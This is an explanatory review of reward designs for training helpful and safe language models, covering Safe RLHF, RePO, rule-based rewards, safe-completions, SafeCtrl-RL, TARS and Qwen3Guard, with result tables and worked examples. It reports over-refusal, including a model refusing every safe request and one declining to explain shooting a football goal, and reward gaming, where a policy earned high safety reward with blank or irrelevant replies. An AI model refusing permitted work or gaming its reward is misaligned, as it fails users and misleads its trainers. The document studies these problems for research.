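Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model whose responses to their test prompts were harmful about half the time. In each of three training rounds, they collected responses from the latest model, had people annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses.

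| Round | Resulting policy | Limit on average cost | Reward model: ranking accuracy | Cost model: ranking accuracy | Cost model: accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaver-v1 | 0 | 78.1% | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | Beaver-v2 | −3 | 75.7% | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | Beaver-v3 | −3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In direct comparisons by human evaluators, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

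To test whether annotating helpfulness and harmlessness separately helps, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses and trained a policy with conventional RLHF. The policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

Safe RLHF also compares the moving multiplier with a fixed one by training on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The lowest two and highest three improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. The values 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier. This supports the moving multiplier, though not conclusively. A fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would give nearly the same objective, so the advantage may have come from adjusting the weight during training, or from none of the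 seven values being close enough to the best fixed weight.

### What an average limit permits

Suppose a policy writes four toasts with costs of −1, −1, −1 and +2, and the last one leaks the neighbour's diagnosis. The average is −0.25, so the policy meets a limit of zero despite the leak. A stricter limit can still allow this. Costs of −5, −5, −5 and +2 average −3.25, which satisfies the limit of −3 used in the later rounds.

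Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in training (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, 2024). They started with a model for which nearly half of the responses were unsafe. Its average cost was already below the limit, so further training with that limit did not make it safer.

Their alternative, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$. The four toasts then have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the safe ones no longer offset the leak. The penalty weight rises, up to a cap, whenever any response in a batch has a positive cost, and it never falls. RePO trains safe responses for helpfulness alone. OpenAI later multiplied helpfulness by safety, which also acts on individual responses.

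Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses with cost of 0 or less | Responses GPT-4 judged safe | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
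| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below zero, but 23% of its responses still had a positive cost, meaning they were scored as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to about 9%.

GPT-4's verdicts were much harsher than the cost model's. The two sets of verdicts came from partly different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Peng and colleagues had used the same cost model for training and for grading. A limit on cost constrains the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero.

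Style could contribute to such errors, since nothing in the cost model's training separates the tone of a refusal from what the response discloses. When Dai and colleagues attacked Beaver-v1, one response declined to discuss murder weapons, described some anyway and then declined again. They don't report the cost model's score for this response, so we don't know whether the refusals made the score too low. But the response resembles the toast that reveals the diagnosis after an apology, and Beaver-v1 had already been through a round of safety training.

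Other researchers have proposed different limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a probabilistic guarantee. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an average reveals little about rare, catastrophic responses. They constrain the whole distribution of costs, so that at every cost level the trained policy should be no more likely to exceed that level than a reference policy. Many safe responses then can't offset a rare disaster, but the standard is relative, so if the reference policy sometimes leaks diagnoses, the trained policy could too.

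### Complexity, instability and over-refusal

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes three further criticisms of Safe RLHF. The method is complex because it needs an additional model and updates the policy and the multiplier together. Those updates can be unstable because they depend on noisy estimates from the policy's own varied responses. The trained models also tend to over-refuse.

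Safe RLHF is complex to run. Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on computing equipment, and each round of data collection took about three weeks. The evidence on whether the method causes over-refusal is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that it lowered the helpfulness score of both models, while Dai and colleagues' human evaluators found Beaver-v3 far more helpful than Alpaca-7B. The studies used different prompts and scorers, and a lower helpfulness score is only indirect evidence of refusals.

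In reply, Zhang and colleagues propose risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA). It trains the policy for helpfulness first and then for safety, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It also replaces plain averages with risk measures intended to suppress rare but severe harms. The practical version fixes the multiplier at a deliberately high value during the safety step. The developer then averages the parameters of the helpfulness-trained and safety-trained models in a chosen ratio. This avoids the unstable updates, but the developer again has to choose the trade-off by hand.

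Zhang and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to judge responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. RSA did better overall than the Beaver models. Style may explain part of this result, because the practical version of RSA wrote longer answers to the ordinary prompts than any Beaver model, and a judge may mistake length for helpfulness. They also acknowledge that many safety requirements, such as protecting privacy and reducing social bias, can't be reduced to a single constraint.

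### Harm categories and severity levels

Safe RLHF's annotators considered 14 kinds of harm, but the cost model learned only which response was worse and whether each was safe. A cost of +2 could mean an insult or a leaked diagnosis. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, released a dataset that records more of this information. It has about 265,000 prompt–response pairs with labels for 19 harm categories and three levels of severity:

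- Minor harm has a brief, small effect on individuals, who can recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It may seriously hurt individuals or have a limited effect on groups, and it calls for government or professional intervention.
- Severe harm is widespread and long-lasting, often targets groups, and requires a national or international response.

The categories include privacy violation, discriminatory behaviour, insulting behaviour and several kinds of crime, which roughly match the privacy, bias, toxicity and legality dimensions. The categories overlap, so separate penalties could count one offence twice. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and Ji and colleagues also found associations between insults and discrimination and between privacy violations and cybercrime.

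The dataset also includes separate and overall preferences, which Ji and colleagues used to train three Alpaca models. The table gives each model's win rate against the same model before this training.

| Model | Overall preference: helpfulness / harmlessness | Separate preferences: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
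| Alpaca3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Training on separate preferences gave better results in all six comparisons, though the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca1 was negligible. The training method also differed, with conventional training for overall preferences and Safe RLHF for separate ones, so the gains can't be attributed to the annotation alone.

The cost model in this experiment still used only the safe-or-unsafe label and the harmlessness ranking. Ji and colleagues used the categories and severity levels to train a separate guard model. The guard model correctly classified 93% of responses as safe or unsafe, but it assigned the correct severity level to only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones. A developer who used its severity predictions to set larger penalties for worse harms would often set the wrong penalty.

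## OpenAI's rule-based rewards and safe-completions

Safe RLHF relies on human annotators to judge what is harmful, so a developer who changes the safety rules may have to pay for new annotations. OpenAI has published two methods in which a language model applies written rules instead. Rule-based rewards, from 2024, add a safety score to a helpfulness score, while safe-completions, from August 2025, multiply the two. Most of the results are about helpfulness and safety, but OpenAI also measured the style of refusals in its experiments with rule-based rewards.

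### From written rules to a score

Annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who, when ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Vague instructions can also produce a model that is judgmental or overly cautious, and fixing these faults often means relabelling data or collecting more.

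Mu and colleagues kept an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests. To its score they added a second one based on rules, which depend on the type of response a request calls for:

- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. It suits requests for criminal advice or hate speech.
- A soft refusal is for users who express a wish to harm themselves or ask how to do it. It acknowledges the person's emotional state, encourages them to seek help and declines to describe methods.
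- Compliance is for safe requests, including those close to the boundary, such as a request to classify hateful text.

The researchers broke the rules down into 21 propositions that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's morals or includes disallowed content. A language model grader answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses the probability of a "yes".

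Mu and colleagues observed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a long set of rules. On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader was right 94% of the time on average, and the smallest 44%. The largest was right 97% of the time for disallowed content and 91% for judgmental language. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant later suggested narrower questions as a remedy for judges that favour apologies.

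The grader's answers also give a probability for each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. The total reward for response *c* to prompt *p* is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpful-only score, each $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 weights, depending on the response type.

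To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each prompt. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with disallowed content. The rules determine their order, and the fitting procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,c_a,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

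where *D* is the set of comparisons and $c_a$ is the response that should rank higher. A comparison adds nothing to the loss once $c_a$ leads by at least one point. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

### One refusal through the scoring

When asked how to create a bomb, a model trained only for helpfulness apologised, wrote that it did not want to provide such information, and added that its role was to be useful and safe. Mu and colleagues classed this as a judgmental refusal. The model trained with rules replied, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

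The researchers also tried setting the class weights by hand, and these are simple enough to work through. An ideal response earns 1 point and one with flaws of style earns 1/3. An unacceptable or illogical response loses 1/3, and disallowed content loses 1. Suppose the grader gives the judgmental refusal a 5% probability of being ideal, 10% of being acceptable with flaws of style, 80% of being unacceptable, 3% of being illogical and 2% of being disallowed. These probabilities are invented. The rule score is then

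$$0.05 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.80 + 0.03) - 0.02 = -0.21$$

The table compares this refusal with two other responses, again using invented scores.

| Response | Rule score | Helpful-only score | Total | Total with rule score × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 9.20 |
| Judgmental refusal | −0.21 | 1.50 | 1.29 | −0.63 |
| Bomb-making instructions | −0.97 | 1.80 | 0.83 | −7.93 |

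With the original weights, the instructions rank last, but the judgmental refusal ranks above the brief one because its helpful-only score is higher. Multiplying the rule score by ten gives the right order, with the brief refusal first, the judgmental refusal second and the instructions last.

The policies Mu and colleagues trained with hand-set weights behaved similarly. With the original weights, the policy avoided disallowed content in 96.2% of responses, but only 2.9% of its responses to requests calling for a hard refusal were in the ideal style. With weights ten times as large, these figures rose to 98.6% and 67.5%, but the share of safe requests that the policy answered without over-refusing fell from 90.3% to 87.7%.

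Large weights can also overwhelm the helpful-only reward model's score. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company makes the rules only as strong as they need to be, so that the reward model can still give a strong signal on writing style. This is a form of separation, in which the reward model handles general writing quality and the rules cover only specified behaviour. But because the total reward is a sum, a high enough helpful-only score can still make up for disallowed content.

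### Comparison with human feedback

For a baseline, Mu and colleagues had experienced annotators rate four responses to each safety-related prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The first policy they trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added examples of bad refusals and retrained the baseline.

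The table gives results for the largest policies, which were comparable in size to GPT-4. In the human evaluation, researchers from the team judged responses without knowing which model wrote them. The last column covers 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Training | No disallowed content (human evaluation) | No over-refusal (human evaluation) | F1 score | No disallowed content (WildChat) |
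|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards reduced over-refusal from about 15% with human feedback to 3%, but they also let more disallowed content through. On WildChat, 4.0% of responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the baseline. Rule-based rewards have the highest F1 score, a kind of average of the two percentages from the human evaluation, because F1 counts unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals as equally bad. A developer who considers any disallowed content unacceptable could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model.

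The researchers calculated the WildChat figures using the same propositions they had used in training, which could make the rule-based model look better than it is. Llama Guard 2, a separate guard model, gave similar results, with 95.2% for rule-based rewards and 98.8% for human feedback.

### What the ablations changed

In the ablations, Mu and colleagues used a smaller policy and removed or changed one part of the method at a time. "Ideal refusal style" in the table is the share of responses to hard-refusal prompts that refused in exactly the way the rules describe.

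| Training | Ideal refusal style | No disallowed content | No over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0.0% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human feedback | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules without the helpful-only score on safety prompts | 74.4% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Rules without fine-tuning on ideal responses first | 61.7% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ideal responses, then the helpful-only reward | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |

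The headings of the last two columns in the paper's appendix contradict its text for these rows, and the figures here follow the text.

When a policy fine-tuned on ideal refusals was then trained by reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward and no rules, none of its refusals had the ideal style. The human-feedback policy had the best refusal style, but it refused about a quarter of safe requests.

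Larger graders led to fewer unnecessary refusals, but safety stayed about the same. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with mid-sized ones and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that a weak grader mostly rewards refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well, while a mid-sized grader teaches it to refuse less often but can't reliably recognise good style.

Raising the proportion of prompts that call for a hard refusal made the policy safer but increased over-refusal. Soft refusals were initially poor in style, but they improved when the researchers raised the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to about equal. The other safety measures did not get worse.

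The rules could also correct a reward model that favoured refusing. Adding them to the human-feedback reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced over-refusal by 10 points and improved safety.

### Safety rules that are about style

Most of the 15 propositions for hard refusals concern how the model refuses. They cover apologies, judgmental language, references to a law or policy, claims to have human emotions, and additional content after the refusal. Only the propositions about disallowed content and compliance concern what the response gives the user. The method's "safety" score therefore partly measures style.

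Some propositions concern both style and safety, so they can't be cleanly assigned to either. Telling a user "That's a stupid question" is a fault of tone, and a developer who scores toxicity would also count it as a safety failure. In a conversation about suicide, a cold or accusing refusal might harm the person even if it discloses no method.

A developer can still tell a clumsy refusal from a dangerous answer, because separate propositions cover apologies and disallowed content. A response that apologises and then explains how to build a bomb should fail on disallowed content.

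### From refusing requests to scoring outputs

Rule-based rewards depend on deciding which requests the model should refuse, but a harmful request can look innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to either comply or refuse, answered the technically worded version in full, with currents, battery types and wire lengths. It refused the version that sounded more suspicious, although both asked for the same information.

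Safe-completion training scores the response instead. In a first stage, the model learns from examples that answer directly, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each response to a safety-related prompt:

- The safety score *s* is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's safety rules and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Values in between are for borderline, minor violations.
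- The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

For the ignition question, the scores might look like this. The values are invented.

| Response | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with currents and wire lengths | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
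| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No specifications, but relevant standards and a checklist for suppliers | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average is about 0.27. If GRPO compared these three responses, only the safe partial answer would have a positive advantage, so training would discourage both the dangerous answer and the bare refusal. If the policy wrote only dangerous answers and bare refusals, the refusals would have the positive advantage. Training can reinforce a useful alternative only if the policy produces one at least occasionally.

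OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour, which now depend mainly on whether a response would make harm materially easier. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not practical instructions. It should still refuse a user who clearly states a plan to hurt people, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Helpfulness here is broader than style. A clear, courteous refusal and a relevant checklist may both receive a higher *h*, and the experiments do not separate the effect of style from that of content.

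### Results for safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two models built similarly to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in much more than their safety training. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model wrote four responses to each prompt. A reasoning model graded the responses as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

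In the controlled experiment, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could be innocent or harmful. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for illicit help. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on every type of prompt.

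The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model can gain one or two points by adding advice or alternatives to its refusals, without giving users anything they asked for. Whether this makes the model more helpful depends on how much one values the alternatives.

The researchers also had a model rate how harmful the unsafe responses were. In both comparisons, safe-completions shifted the ratings from moderate or high harm towards low or negligible. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the safe-completion model matched the refusal model for safety and scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness.

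Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety rules then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. A model's helpfulness win rate is the share of comparisons in which reviewers judged its response strictly more helpful.

| Comparison | Model | Judged safe | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
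| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completions. The share for GPT-5 Thinking was half that for o3. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they considered safety and helpfulness together.

These results support the approach as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the effect of multiplication. The two controlled models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their rewards, and none of the comparisons replaced the product with a sum or a gate.

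### Trade-offs inside a product

As in the toast example, multiplying helpfulness by safety works as a gate only when the safety score is zero. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.6 earns 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.5 earns only 0.5.

Helpfulness can offset a low safety score only up to a point, because *h* can't exceed 1 and so the reward can't exceed *s*. A response with a safety score of 0.6 therefore never beats a fully safe one with a helpfulness score above 0.6. This is a practical reason to reward indirect help, since better safe alternatives leave less room for borderline responses to win. A bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 earns a reward of at most 0.1, which a borderline response can beat much more easily.

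Whether the remaining trade-off is a problem depends on what the intermediate scores mean. If a score of 0.6 means that an answer has slightly more detail than the rules call for, trading some safety for usefulness may be acceptable. But if it reflects uncertainty in the grading about whether the response reveals someone's medical diagnosis, a response that does reveal it could still receive a high reward for being helpful.

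### A threshold gate

*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, May 2026) combines a product with a threshold. The method trains a separate agent, rather than the language model, to choose among 11 ways of revising the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The model responds again after each revision until its response scores well enough or it runs out of attempts.

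An LLM judge gives each response a quality score *q*, based on coherence and relevance, and a safety score *s*. Coherence is part of stylistic quality, while relevance has more to do with helpfulness, so *q* mixes the two. The basic reward is

$$r(q,s) = q^{\alpha\beta}\, s^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

α sets the balance between quality and safety, and β controls how sharply the reward falls as either score drops. Orme and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and β = 10, which gives $q^6 s^4$. They then apply a gate:

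$$r_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} r(q,s) & \text{if the lowest critical safety score is at least } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The critical scores cover harms such as toxicity, hate and violence, and the paper gives 0.8 as an example of θ. Because the gate uses the lowest score, a good result for violence can't make up for a bad one for hate.

The earlier pair of responses shows why the gate matters. Suppose one has a quality score of 1 and a safety score of 0.6, and the other has a quality score of 0.5 and a safety score of 1. Without the gate, their rewards are $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$ and $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$, so the less safe response gets about eight times the reward. The steeper formula penalizes both weaknesses more than OpenAI's product does, especially poor quality. If the safety score of 0.6 reflects a critical failure, the gate cancels the first reward and leaves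 the second at 0.016.

Above the threshold, higher quality can still make up for lower safety. A response with a quality score of 1 and critical and overall safety scores of 0.8 earns about 0.41, while a fully safe one with a quality score of 0.85 earns about 0.38. The strictness of the boundary depends on the chosen threshold, and its effect also depends on the judge. If the judge grades a harmful response repeatedly, passing it 60% of the time and giving it zero otherwise, the response's average reward is 60% of what it would earn by always passing.

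A gate gives zero reward to every response that fails, whether narrowly or badly, so training does not favor less harmful failures. Under GRPO, if every response in a group fails, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no training signal. OpenAI's graded safety score avoids this problem if at least some failures score above zero. This may help explain why safe-completion models' remaining failures were less severe, although Yuan and colleagues did not isolate the effect.

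Orme and colleagues tested the method on four small models, most of them chosen because they were prone to unsafe responses. The average combined score for quality and safety rose from 0.305 without safeguards to 0.818. The best fixed way of revising the prompt reached 0.807, so learning to choose among revisions added little on average. The experiments compared different ways of revising prompts and different values of α and β, so they don't show how much the gate contributed. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

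### Safe-completions in 2026

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes safe-completion training as a further step after the rule-based rewards OpenAI developed for GPT-4, and says GPT-5's reasoning and chat models were the first to use it. OpenAI was still using the term a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section called "Safe Completions", whose main measure is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety rules do not disallow. For agents, which can act through software tools, the evaluation covers the model's actions as well as its text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, also includes sections on safe completions.

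According to the system card, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", a style fault that the 2024 rules targeted. The system card's section on safe completions reports evaluations but gives no reward formula, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still trains models by multiplying *h* and *s*.

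Refusals also remain part of the system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also ran tests that used adversarial prompts to seek disallowed help with cyberattacks, and it counted refusals as successes. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

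## Three experiments that compare mixed and separate rewards: TARS, Qwen3Guard and RLMR

OpenAI's comparisons of safe-completions couldn't isolate the effect of the reward. Three other experiments from 2025 come closer, because in each the researchers trained the same starting model with different rewards. TARS and Qwen3Guard concern helpfulness and safety. RLMR comes closest to testing style, because it separates writing quality from compliance with instructions such as word limits, but it doesn't test safety.

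### TARS: different rewards for different prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write out its reasoning about a request before answering. Their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), starts with a light round of imitation training on about 3,600 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It then trains the model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses to each.

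Some of the prompts are harmful. The rest are split equally between ordinary harmless requests and ambiguous ones, which are harmless but sound suspicious, such as a request for a tutorial on running a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure. The reward depends on the type of prompt:

$$r = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_n & \text{for a harmless or ambiguous prompt} \end{cases}$$

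The format score $r_f$ is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The safety score $r_s$ comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a guard model that rates the final answer from 0 to 1 for harm on topics such as harassment, hate and violence. With $s_{\max}$ as the highest of these ratings,

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\max} < 0.1 \\ 1 - s_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

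For the other prompts, $r_n$ is the score from GRM, a general preference reward model, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

Like the gate in SafeCtrl-RL, $r_s$ depends on the worst rating, but it isn't a strict gate. An answer whose worst rating is 0.6 for violence still gets 0.4, which could be above average if the other answers in its group score lower.

TARS separates rewards by type of prompt, not by the qualities of a single response. It gives an answer to a harmful prompt no credit for helpfulness or style, and it gives an answer to a harmless prompt no separate safety score. The request for a funny toast about a neighbour is harmless, so only GRM would score the toast that reveals the diagnosis. TARS has no fallback like the one in Meta's rule for Llama 2, which used the safety score whenever it was very low, whatever the type of prompt.

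### What the TARS ablation found

Kim and colleagues first trained on harmful prompts alone, with only the safety reward. The reward soon levelled off and the responses became much shorter. They note that the policy could get a high reward on a question about making a Molotov cocktail by giving an apology, a blank response or an irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet.

A model trained this way also refused harmless requests. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that "providing instructions would be risky" and offered to discuss the rules instead. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and other prompts answered the question, but its advice to shoot just before the ball reaches the goal was unhelpful.

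The researchers then compared two remedies:

- They mixed in harmless prompts and scored them with GRM, while keeping the safety reward for harmful prompts. This is the TARS design.
- They used GRM as the reward for harmful prompts.

They also combined the two, mixing in harmless prompts and using GRM for all prompts. This version is the closest to using a single preference reward.

Kim and colleagues plotted each trained model's safety against its compliance. Safety was the share of attacks the model withstood on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, averaged over four attack methods. Compliance was the share of questions the model didn't refuse on XSTest, a benchmark from which they used the harmless but suspicious-sounding questions.

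The curves for the two remedies lay close together, and the researchers describe the combined version's curve as shifted but equivalent. So separate rewards did not clearly reduce over-refusal at a given level of safety. Their advantage was a wider range of results, including safer models that refused more often. Kim and colleagues are referring to this range when they call separate rewards "more effective in expanding" the trade-off.

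Even the wider range may not come from the rewards. Kim and colleagues trained TARS on five mixtures of prompts, with between 10% and 90% harmful, and a larger share of harmful prompts made the policy both safer and more likely to refuse. Varying the mixture would therefore spread out the results whatever the reward. The main confound is that the prompts changed along with the scoring. The comparison is also presented only as curves, without numerical results or error estimates, so small differences are hard to judge.

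GRM may have done well on harmful prompts because it had learned to give harmful answers low scores. If so, the ablation compares a specialised safety score with a general score that already reflects safety, and a weaker preference model might have done worse.

Adding ambiguous prompts to the data had a clearer effect. It reduced refusals without making the policy less safe. The reward for those prompts was the ordinary GRM score, so this improvement didn't require a new kind of reward.

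### Qwen3Guard: why a safety score alone favours refusal

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a guard model that labels responses as safe, controversial or unsafe and detects refusals. The team tested it as a source of rewards by training Qwen3-4B, an open model that can answer directly or reason in writing first.

All the training prompts were harmful and came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain and disguised harmful requests. The researchers had Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each prompt and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left about 13,700 training samples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for the direct mode. The training algorithm, GSPO, is related to GRPO and also compares responses within a group.

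The first reward, which the Qwen Team calls guard-only, is 1 if the guard model labels both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A controversial label counts as a failure.

A refusal earns the full reward almost every time. A careful, informative answer can earn the same reward but is more likely to fail. Suppose a group contains four refusals and four attempts at a useful answer, and the guard model fails one of the attempts, which scores 0. The average reward is then 7/8, or 0.875. Each refusal is 0.125 above that average, while the four attempts are on average 0.125 below it. Training therefore shifts the policy towards refusing, even though three of the four attempts were safe. Since every training prompt was harmful, nothing in the guard-only reward counteracted this shift.

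The second reward, the hybrid, adds a helpfulness score *h* from a reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the response is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe response cannot score above −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal cannot score above −5. These caps work much like a gate within each response, as long as safe answers usually score well above −5.

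Suppose the policy writes a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 4, a refusal with −1 and a safe alternative with 2. Their rewards are −10, −5 and 2, which average about −4.3, so only the safe alternative has a positive advantage. If the group contains only refusals and harmful answers, the refusals have the positive advantage, as with safe-completions.

### Results for the two Qwen3Guard rewards

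The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The Qwen Team measured safety with an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, and with WildGuard, a separate guard model, to avoid grading with the model that supplied the rewards. WildGuard also measured refusals. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Mode and reward | Safe (LLM judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard wins | Mathematics (AIME25) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
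|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: original model | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct: hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning: original model | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
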